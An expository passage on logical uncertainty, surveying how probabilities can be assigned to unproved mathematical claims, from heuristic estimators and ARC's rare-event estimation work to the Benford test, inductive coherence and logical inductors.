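We can now decide whether to run another test. Suppose that accepting a composite number as prime would cost $1,000. After a number passes ten tests, the expected loss from accepting it is about 95 cents. Another test would catch at least three quarters of the remaining composite numbers, so it is worth about 71 cents. After nineteen passes, a twentieth test is worth less than a thousandth of a cent.

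Most mathematical checks don't have a known error rate. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. They learn that setting the height to 0 gives the correct area for a flat ring, a check that any correct formula must pass. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes at 0.1, so their confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The 0.1 is a guess. If the person had adjusted the formula until it fitted the simple cases, a wrong one would probably pass too, and raising the 0.1 to 0.45 would leave them about 53% sure.

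### Fair bets with limited time

The coherent probability that a remote digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, so we need some other reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.91. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, looks for one in fair bets. For a single question, the best price is always 0 or 1, and a program could print the right one without calculating anything. MacFie therefore evaluates a method over a class of questions. The method must produce a price for each question within a time limit, and a better method has a lower average penalty on the questions that come up in practice.

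Suppose the class consists of remote digits, a tenth of which are 7s, and we use the squared-error penalty. Assigning probability 0.1 to "this digit is 7" every time gives an average penalty of 0.09, while assigning 0.91 gives about 0.75. Computing each digit would reduce the penalty to 0 but take too long. We use the average penalty because if we judged each method by its worst question, a probability of 1/2 would be best whenever the method couldn't solve the whole class.

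In this model, a faster algorithm plays the role that new information plays in ordinary probability, because it lets the person use better methods within the same time limit.

MacFie admits that the choice of class leaves room for disagreement. Gödel thought we could already estimate the probability of some general claims about whole numbers. His example was the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th isn't 0, and he said its probability approaches 1 as people check larger n. The logician George Boolos asked at which n it would pass 0.999. MacFie's model gives no definite answer, because we could place the claim in many classes. The claim may also be undecidable, in which case nobody could settle the bet, so MacFie considers only questions that some program can decide. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has predicted that papers around 2100 will announce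 that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. On MacFie's account, readers would need to know which class and time limit produced that figure.

### Hiding a number's definition

A person who uses the methods above knows that her probabilities are incoherent. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds information, avoids this by turning a mathematical question into an empirical one. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to the sixth decimal of π, using the circle and square from their earlier example. The assistant picks random points in the circle and reports a success whenever one falls inside the square, without mentioning either shape. The statistician knows only that every trial has the same unknown probability θ of success, and that she has to estimate the sixth decimal of 2/θ. She isn't told that θ is 2/π, which makes 2/θ equal to π.

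She might start by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes each value of the sixth decimal about equally likely too. If 637 of the first 1,000 points succeed, her estimate of θ is 638/1002, or about 0.637. This puts 2/θ at about 3.14, give or take 0.15, so each value of the sixth decimal is still about equally likely. Reducing the typical error to half a millionth would take more than 20 trillion points.

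Her probabilities are coherent because she treats θ as an empirical quantity, like the bias of a coin. She can use Bayes' theorem to learn from data and decide whether more points are worth obtaining, as Savage wanted.

She gives up the requirement to use all her evidence, and here that does serious harm. She knows geometry and the first five decimals of π, and could find the sixth with pencil and paper long before the assistant had picked a trillion points. If she learns where θ comes from, the ordinary rules require her to be certain of the digit immediately. There is also no rule for what the assistant should hide.

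A density estimate also leaves out evidence, because a prior of 1/ln N that N is prime depends only on the size of N. This is much less harmful, since most of the omitted evidence would take a lot of computation to use. Easily checked facts, such as N's last digit, can be included by estimating the density of primes among numbers that share them.

### Estimating from the structure of a calculation

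Even when nobody has counted a suitable class, we can sometimes estimate the parts of a problem and combine the estimates, usually by multiplying. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state the rule behind this in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) and know of no connection between A and B, we estimate P(A ∧ B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if we find a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

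Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If these events were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², giving about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. They are not independent, so we correct the estimate for each prime divisor. Independence would make both numbers odd a quarter of the time, but x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time and we multiply the estimate by 2. The probability that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, rather than the 4/9 that independence would give, so we multiply by 3/4. The correction for 5 is 15/16. The corrections for all the primes multiply to about 1.32. If we also let the density of primes vary with x, the estimate for pairs below a million is 8,248, and the true number is 8,169.

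The uncorrected estimate is the same for pairs that differ by 1, so it predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that their probabilities measure only the uncertainty that would remain if the independence assumptions were right, not the risk of having missed a connection. Someone who bets at these probabilities could therefore lose money. Correcting the probability from 1 to 0 also breaks the ordinary rule for updating, since conditioning can never lower a probability of 1.

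Fermat's Last Theorem gives a less obvious failure. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, cites Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam for a heuristic argument that it is true. There are roughly X² pairs of numbers of about size X. The n-th powers of each pair add up to about Xⁿ, where perfect n-th powers are roughly Xⁿ⁻¹ apart, so we expect about X²/Xⁿ⁻¹ = X³⁻ⁿ solutions of that size. For fourth powers, this estimate halves each time X doubles, so the expected total is finite. For cubes, the estimate is the same at every size, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions. There are none, for reasons that counting pairs doesn't capture.

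The rule is often the only practical option. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can check all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits to see whether any produces 256 zeros. If we treat the steps of the function as independent, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The coherent probability is 0 or 1, but no gambler can exploit the difference between that and 63%.

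Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, to do this kind of reasoning. Its input would be a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and its output a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
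- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, some argument based on the proof keeps its estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Without any argument that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. A small circuit with three input bits shows the difficulty. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two gates outputs 1, and each gate does so for 3/8 of the inputs. Treating the gates as independent gives (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, so they tend to agree, and the correct answer is 2/8, or 25%. Tracking the connections between gates can improve such estimates, but the estimator they built to do this often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. Anyone who trades bets priced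 at such a probability is certain to lose money, even to a gambler who knows nothing about the circuit.

A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and their estimated sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead even a good estimator.

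The later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for some class are too low by 2 on average, it should already have raised them.

The approach works only if large failures of independence have reasons that someone could find. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls a similar idea the "no-miracle" principle. He argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it.

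### Competing with random sampling

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimators to predict how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The event's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

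In 2025, ARC adopted a more limited goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any neural network, a short explanation of the network's structure would let an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The first version had the same flaw that MacFie found with single questions, because the "explanation" could state the answer. ARC's revised version tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

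Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses a problem from number theory to show how a structural estimate differs from sampling. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar. The structural estimate presumes that the scores are independent and average 0, so the 1,000 results give no information about the rest, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is within 0.001 of 0, so the structural estimate is much closer. But it relies on an independence claim that nobody has proved, and it could be badly wrong if the scores had a hidden pattern.

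By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had a method that could compete with sampling at estimating the size of the region where several random linear inequalities all hold. It had also extended the method to some other random problems, including estimating the proportion of truth assignments that satisfy a random formula. It later found an algorithm that outperforms sampling, on average, for simple neural networks with random weights.

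Progress on networks with more structure has been slower. According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used a model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that certain random networks have nearly independent outputs. They proposed these networks as a test case for ARC's conjecture that very unlikely behaviour has an explanation that a program can check.

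A trained network works because of the connections between its parts, so assuming the parts are independent is a much worse starting point. In ARC's later account, a researcher admits that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem that involves finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate. ARC also has no exact definition of the "mechanistic" estimates that its principle requires.

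## Computing probabilities that become coherent in the limit

A program that assigned probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic would have to choose its own reference classes and make its estimates consistent with one another. Some programs can approximate a coherent assignment, but the hard part is making the estimates reasonable before the proofs are found.

### Why coherence in the limit is a weak test

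In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues define an approximation scheme as a program M that takes a whole number n and a sentence φ, and outputs a fraction Mₙ(φ) from 0 to 1. This is the scheme's estimate of the probability of φ at stage n. The scheme is coherent in the limit if the estimates for each sentence converge as n grows and the limits form a coherent assignment. Demski's method of drawing programs at random leads to a scheme that is coherent in the limit.

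Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities at any particular stage. Suppose we alter Demski's scheme so that it gives 0.91 to "the k-th digit of π is a 7" for the first 10ᵏ stages and then follows the original. For each sentence, the altered estimates differ from the original ones at only finitely many stages, so they converge to the same values. The altered scheme is therefore still coherent in the limit, although it gives every digit far enough along a 91% chance of being a 7 until long after a program could have computed it.

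Demski also required stage n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This rules out the altered scheme, but a scheme can still give a sentence any probability until it finds a proof. Such estimates don't help someone decide whether a program is worth running, because they may become reasonable only after the program has finished.

A program can easily give every theorem probability 1 in the limit by starting every sentence at 0, searching through all proofs, and changing a sentence's value to 1 when it finds a proof. (This program isn't even coherent in the limit, because an undecidable sentence and its negation both stay at 0.) A useful test has to concern a program's estimates before it finds a proof.

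### The Benford test

In 2015, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for programs that assign probabilities quickly. It uses a function with three rules:

- 3 ↑¹ k = 3ᵏ
- 3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3
- 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1))

The test concerns the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3. For n = 1 this is 3³ = 27, and for n = 2 it is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3 it is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, where each three is the exponent of the one below it, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

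All these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with 1, including six of the first twenty. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k × log₁₀ 3, and the fractional parts of these multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀ 3 is irrational. The powers of 3 therefore follow Benford's law, which gives the frequency of a first digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

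A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is 1" converge to log₁₀ 2 as n grows, and it computes each probability within a time limit that depends on the sentence's position in a list of all sentences. This limit is far too short for computing the digit.

The value 0.301 is only a good answer if nobody can quickly do better. The numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are a tiny selection from the powers of 3, and they might have a pattern of their own. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the truth-values look like tosses of a biased coin. More generally, they call a sequence of decidable sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a part of it where the proportion of theorems is noticeably different from p. If a program k bits long picks out m sentences, the proportion of theorems among them must be within

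c × k × √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. For a million sentences, this margin is about 0.0016 × c × k. The formula comes from a theorem about real coin tosses, which stay within such a margin with probability 1 if c is large enough.

Anyone could pass the original test by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised Benford test prevents this by requiring the probabilities to converge to p on every irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes. In effect, it automates the choice of a reference class:

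1. To price a sentence, the algorithm considers all the short programs that accept the sentence. Each program represents a class to which the sentence belongs.
2. For each candidate probability P and each class Y, it looks for a class X with a short description such that the proportion of theorems among the sentences in both X and Y is close to P. It counts only sentences that it can settle in the time allowed.
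3. It outputs the P that does best against the least favourable Y.

A class with a short description is therefore better than a contrived one, and the chosen probability must still hold when the class is narrowed.

The time limit allows at least N⁵ steps for the N-th sentence on the list. If the list is ordered by length, a 60-bit sentence is at around position 10¹⁸, so N⁵ is about 10⁹⁰, and the algorithm is "quick" only compared with calculating numbers like 3 ↑³ 3.

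The algorithm outputs one number for each sentence and never revises it. We can get an effect similar to revision by asking about ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on, which all mean the same thing but come later and later on the list. The outputs converge to 1 if ψ is a theorem and to 0 if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't know whether the outputs converge when ψ is undecidable. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and converge to a coherent assignment.

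### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* starts from the logical relations between sentences. For example, a program f might output 0, output 1 or run for ever, depending on its input. We can tell without running f that "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" exclude each other, so a good scheme should soon give them probabilities that add up to at most 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on quickly computable if one program prints them in order and reaches φₙ in a time polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs may be extremely long. A scheme M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

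1. Mₙ(0 = 1) converges to 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and T proves φₙ → φₙ₊₁ for every n, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every n, T proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) converges to 1.

These conditions concern the n-th sentence at stage n. If the shortest proof of φₙ has 10ⁿ lines, M must still give a good estimate for φₙ at stage n, even though searching for the proof would take far more than n steps.

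It follows that the estimates for any quickly computable sequence of theorems converge to 1. Suppose every φₙ is a theorem. Then exactly one of the three sentences φₙ, 0 = 1 and 0 = 1 is true, and T can prove this. By condition 3,

Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(0 = 1) + Mₙ(0 = 1) converges to 1.

By condition 1, the last two terms converge to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) converges to 1.

Condition 2 is needed for sequences of sentences that exclude each other, such as "p outputs 1", "p outputs 2", "p outputs 3", …. Let Dₙ be the disjunction of the first n of them. Each Dₙ implies the next, so by condition 2 the estimates for Dₙ converge to some number q. Exactly one of Dₙ₋₁, "p outputs n" and ¬Dₙ is true. The estimates for Dₙ₋₁ and ¬Dₙ converge to q and 1 − q, so the estimates for "p outputs n" converge to 0.

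An inductively coherent scheme is also coherent in the limit. The constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … is quickly computable, so the three conditions apply to it. Condition 2 then makes the estimates for φ converge, and they converge to 1 if φ is a theorem. If φ and ψ provably exclude each other, condition 3 makes the limit for "φ or ψ" equal the sum of the limits for φ and ψ.

To show that such a scheme exists, Garrabrant and colleagues limit each stage of Demski's procedure. At stage n, the procedure draws only 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, runs them for 2ⁿ steps, and checks only proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions.

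The scheme can accept theorems before finding their proofs because one short program prints the whole sequence. Later stages have more draws, so this program is almost certain to come up. It prints only theorems, so it never contradicts anything true, and the scheme eventually finds the contradictions in any earlier lists that conflict with it. From then on, the scheme accepts φₙ because it has already accepted the program that prints φₙ.

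This scheme proves only that inductive coherence is possible. Stage n uses 4ⁿ coin tosses, so stage 5 already has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible outcomes, a number with 309 digits. Calculating an estimate directly would mean checking every outcome.

### Two tests that were hard to combine

Under inductive coherence, the probabilities of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π must approach a total of 1, but they don't each have to approach 0.1. In early 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent scheme to give 0.1, and that it was unclear how to reconcile their approach with the one used for the Benford test.

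| Property | Generalised Benford test | Inductive coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities approach 1 on quickly generated theorems | yes, if a fast program can also recognise them | yes |
| Probabilities approach p on sequences that look like coin tosses | yes | not required |
| Estimates for every sentence converge | unknown in 2015 | yes |
| The limits are coherent | unknown in 2015 | yes |

The Benford algorithm counts how often similar sentences are true, but it never compares the probabilities it assigns to related sentences. The inductively coherent scheme keeps sentences consistent with one another by accepting or rejecting whole lists of them. But a program that prints a list asserts every sentence on it, so it can't give each one a one-in-ten chance. If it guesses the digits instead, the scheme discards the list after the first wrong guess.

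### Prices and traders

*Logical Induction*, published later in 2016, replaces both tests with a single condition about betting. The reasoner acts as de Finetti's bookmaker, but posts a new list of prices every day. The price Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n.

On day n, everyone has a finite set Dₙ of proved sentences, and sentences are added over time but never removed. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A row is still open on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Many open rows contradict PA in ways nobody has found yet, so they are impossible worlds like those Hintikka proposed.

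A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that converts the prices so far into numbers of tickets to buy and sell. For example, a trader might buy tickets on the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sell the same number on the other, with the number equal to the difference in price. At prices of 0.5 and 0.6, it buys 0.1 of a ticket and sells 0.1 of a ticket, for a guaranteed profit of 0.01.

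The number of tickets a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in trading. Otherwise, there might be no price that prevents the trader from profiting. Consider a sentence χ that is equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, χ is true and buying a ticket on it makes a profit. If the price is 0.5 or more, χ is false and selling makes a profit. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would therefore profit at any price. A continuous trader making the same switch has to trade less and less as the price approaches 0.5.

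We measure a trader's success by working out what all its trades so far would be worth in each row that is still open. The trader exploits the prices if, over all days and all open rows, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without bound.

Suppose the bookmaker prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 0.5 every day, its proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one ticket a day. On day 9, a row where 1 + 1 = 2 is false is still open, and in that row the trader has lost 4.5. From day 10 onwards, no such row is open and each ticket is worth 1 in every open row, so the trader exploits the prices and is ahead by 5 on day 10 and by 500 on day 1,000.

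A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten tickets on φ at 0.2 each and ten on ψ at 0.3 each, for a total of 5. Once the proof of φ ∨ ψ appears, φ or ψ is true in every open row, so the tickets are together worth at least 10. This differs from Hacking's account, in which a bet pays only when someone discovers the truth.

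A sequence of prices is called a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. De Finetti's test forbids even a single sure loss, including one that only someone who knew every theorem could see. The logical induction criterion allows losses, even avoidable ones, as long as no polynomial-time trader can keep profiting from them forever.

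### Finding each day's prices

It isn't obvious that a logical inductor exists, since the traders see each day's prices before they trade. *Logical Induction* proves that one does by describing a program that computes the prices. The program combines all the traders into one, then finds prices that this single trader can't exploit.

Suppose a trader's strategy is to buy 2 × (0.7 − p) tickets on φ at price p, where a negative number means selling. The program can set the price at 0.7, where the trader doesn't trade and so can't gain. If a trader buys at every price, the program can set the price at 1, because a ticket is never worth more than that. If a trader sells at every price, the program can set the price at 0. One of these three options is always available because the number of tickets a trader buys varies continuously with the price.

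The same is true for many sentences at once, even if the amount a trader buys of one depends on the prices of the others. We can raise the price of every sentence the trader buys and lower the price of every sentence it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets priced at 1 and sells only tickets priced at 0, so it can't make a profit.

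The exact prices may not be fractions, so on day n the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that keeps the trader's possible gain that day to at most 1/2ⁿ. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The next task is to handle every trader at once:

1. List the traders so that every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere. Trader k joins on day k, so there are only finitely many to deal with on any day.
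2. For each trader, make copies with budgets b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy reduces its trades whenever they could take its total losses beyond its budget.
3. Multiply the trades of each copy by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and add them all together into a single combined trader.
4. Each day, choose prices that limit the combined trader's gain to 1/2ⁿ.

Suppose trader k never loses as much as b after it joins. Its copy with budget b then makes exactly the same trades. If the trader has gained G in some row, its copy contributes G/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ to the combined trader. All the other copies together can lose at most 2, because the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over every k and b is 2. But the combined trader can't gain more than 1, so

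G/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2 ≤ 1, and therefore G ≤ 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

So no trader with limited losses can gain without limit, though the limit on its gains may be high. For trader number 20 with a budget of 1, it is about 6.3 million.

### What follows from the criterion

Each guarantee has a similar proof. If the prices lacked the guaranteed property, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the flaw forever, which the criterion rules out.

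The price of every sentence converges. If the price of a sentence φ kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy a ticket whenever the price fell to 0.4 and sell it when the price rose to 0.6. The trader would gain 0.2 each time and never risk more than 0.4.

The limiting prices form a coherent probability assignment. If the price of a theorem converged to 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day for a profit of about 0.05 each. If φ and ψ excluded each other but the price of φ ∨ ψ converged to something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day.

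**Doubt about undecidable sentences.** If φ is undecidable, its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with 1 to spend could buy one ticket when the price was below 1/2, another when it was below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would never spend more than 1 in total but would own more and more tickets, and a row where φ is true would always stay open. As in Demski's scheme, the price of a complicated undecidable sentence may end up closer to 0 or 1 than the price of a simple one. The price of a true Π₁ sentence that PA can't prove also never approaches 1, which is a drawback of Demski's scheme too.

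**Early belief in theorems.** If a polynomial-time program prints a sequence of theorems, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability given to the nth theorem on day n, converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, and PA can't prove this in general but can prove each instance by running prg. Once n is large enough, the probability of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" must be close to 1 by day n, even if running prg on input n takes 10ⁿ days. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

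The prices also reflect logical relations between sentences before anyone has proved or disproved the sentences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and a fast program can write down the groups, then the total price of the n-th group approaches 3 as n grows. The conditions that inductive coherence places on theorems and on groups of three sentences with exactly one true are special cases of this property, so every logical inductor is also inductively coherent.

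**Frequencies in sequences that look random.** Suppose a fast program prints a sequence of decidable sentences, and a proportion p of them are theorems. Suppose also that no polynomial-time method can pick out an infinite part of the sequence where the proportion is different, even by using past prices or by giving some sentences more weight than others. Then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. If the prices stayed near 0.15 when p was 0.1, a trader could sell a ticket on each sentence and gain an average of about 0.05 per ticket.

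This theorem gives a probability of 10% to "this digit of π is a 7", but only if the digit is far enough along. A program can compute the n-th digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know it by day n, and the price of the correct value would approach 1. *Logical Induction* therefore uses the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for a polynomial-time program to compute all the digits up to that position. If these digits look random to the traders, which nobody has proved, the price approaches 0.1. The 10% is also temporary, because the price of each of these sentences converges to 0 or 1.

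On a similar assumption, the prices for "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is 1" approach 0.301. Logical induction therefore learns frequencies and also becomes coherent in the limit. The methods in the earlier papers could not do both.

The prices are calibrated when the frequency of true sentences converges. For example, if the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 0.8. For some sequences, this fraction never converges. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if a certain remote digit of π, different for each group, is even, and false otherwise. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the prices look badly wrong. For such sequences, *Logical Induction* proves only that the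 average price matches the fraction of true sentences again and again, not that the two stay close.

A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), applies the criterion to programs that may never halt. Suppose a fast program lists programs that never halt, even though PA can't prove that they never halt. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the n-th program halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0, but the price of "the n-th program halts" may stay above 0.

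The reasoner can also assign prices to sentences about its own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". The price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8 as n grows. Today's price for a sentence also approaches the price that the reasoner expects on a given later day, so the reasoner can't predict the direction of its own errors. Researchers later sought the same property in heuristic estimators.

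### What does not follow

The prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day. The program in *Logical Induction* gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences each day, so infinitely many theorems are priced at 0. For most sentences, φ and ¬φ are both priced at 0, and anyone who bought a ticket on each would be certain to gain 1. This doesn't violate the criterion, because every polynomial-time trader is eventually included in the combined trader, and the program then has to price the sentences that trader trades.

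The criterion also allows bad prices on any finite number of days. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. Similarly, the early-belief theorem guarantees only that, for each sequence, the prices Pₙ(φₙ) are close to 1 from some day N onwards. N may be enormous, so the result doesn't limit the price of any one theorem on any particular day.

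The trader in the simplest proof shows why. It buys a ticket on φₙ when the price is below 0.9, waits for the proof, gains at least 0.1, and then looks for another underpriced ticket. If it is number 20 on the list, the earlier bound allows it to do this about 63 million times. Each proof may take 10ⁿ days, and the trader doesn't trade while it waits, so the prices can stay too low without the bookmaker losing any more money. Cleverer traders would correct the prices sooner, but they may come later on the list, where the bound is weaker.

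For each sentence and margin of error, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit, but no program can compute such a day for every sentence and margin. If one could, we could run the logical inductor until that day and read off the price. This would compute a coherent assignment for PA, which is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) similarly concludes that logical omniscience is uncomputable for sentences of arithmetic as well as unrealistic. It suggests that probabilities over impossible worlds might avoid this problem. Logical inductors use such worlds to value trades, but their prices are coherent only in the limit, which they never reach.

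The program also needs far too much computation to be usable. Pricing only fifty sentences in steps of 0.01 would allow 101⁵⁰ possible lists of prices, more than 10¹⁰⁰, and the proof provides no faster method than searching through them. Allowing only simpler traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n², would reduce the computation, but the prices would follow fewer patterns. *Logical Induction* calls the algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

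The algorithm doesn't select which questions to work on. It can supply the probability of 0.1 that someone needs to decide whether to compute a remote digit, but computing that probability may cost much more than any prize for naming the digit.

Logical inductors only partly solve two older problems. An engineer planning for a fault report that won't occur needs a probability conditional on that report. Until the simulation's output is proved, the report can have a positive probability, so the conditional probability is at least defined. But Garrabrant and colleagues say it's unclear whether logical inductors give good answers about false suppositions. They also don't know whether a new theory would gain support from evidence already known, as general relativity did from Mercury's orbit.

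### Whether guarantees about the limit are useful

Real reasoners stop after finitely many days, and they can't use the criterion to check whether the probabilities they have by then are reasonable, since any finite list of probabilities could be part of a logical inductor's early history. Limit coherence had the same weakness. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that people may disagree about how well the algorithm meets a standard if it does so only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

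Part of the reply is that the guarantees concern when the prices become accurate relative to the proofs. Limit coherence alone allows a scheme to wait for every proof. A logical inductor can't do this indefinitely on any sequence of provable sentences that a polynomial-time program can generate, and its prices can become accurate ahead of the proofs by a margin that grows without limit. The guarantees also aren't limited to the n-th sentence on the n-th day. Applying the same theorem separately to the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences shows that the prices eventually keep up with two sentences a day, and similar arguments cover any polynomial rate.

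Garrabrant and colleagues don't expect anyone to run the algorithm. In their 2017 paper, they argue that practical programs will rely on heuristics and approximations, which scientists can more easily make reliable if they can relate them to an ideal algorithm with known properties. They also admit that how a logical inductor revises its probabilities isn't very transparent. A price may change because of the combined trades of thousands of programs, and none of those trades has to correspond to a reason a mathematician would recognise.

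The restriction to sequences matters more in some applications than in others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers two programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One kind cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If it has to act before it finds a proof, it needs a probability instead, and Levine suggests using the price that a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates". For a single unfamiliar opponent, the criterion doesn't restrict that price on any given day. The guarantees would apply only if the program met a long sequence of opponents whose behaviour had a pattern that a polynomial-time trader could exploit.
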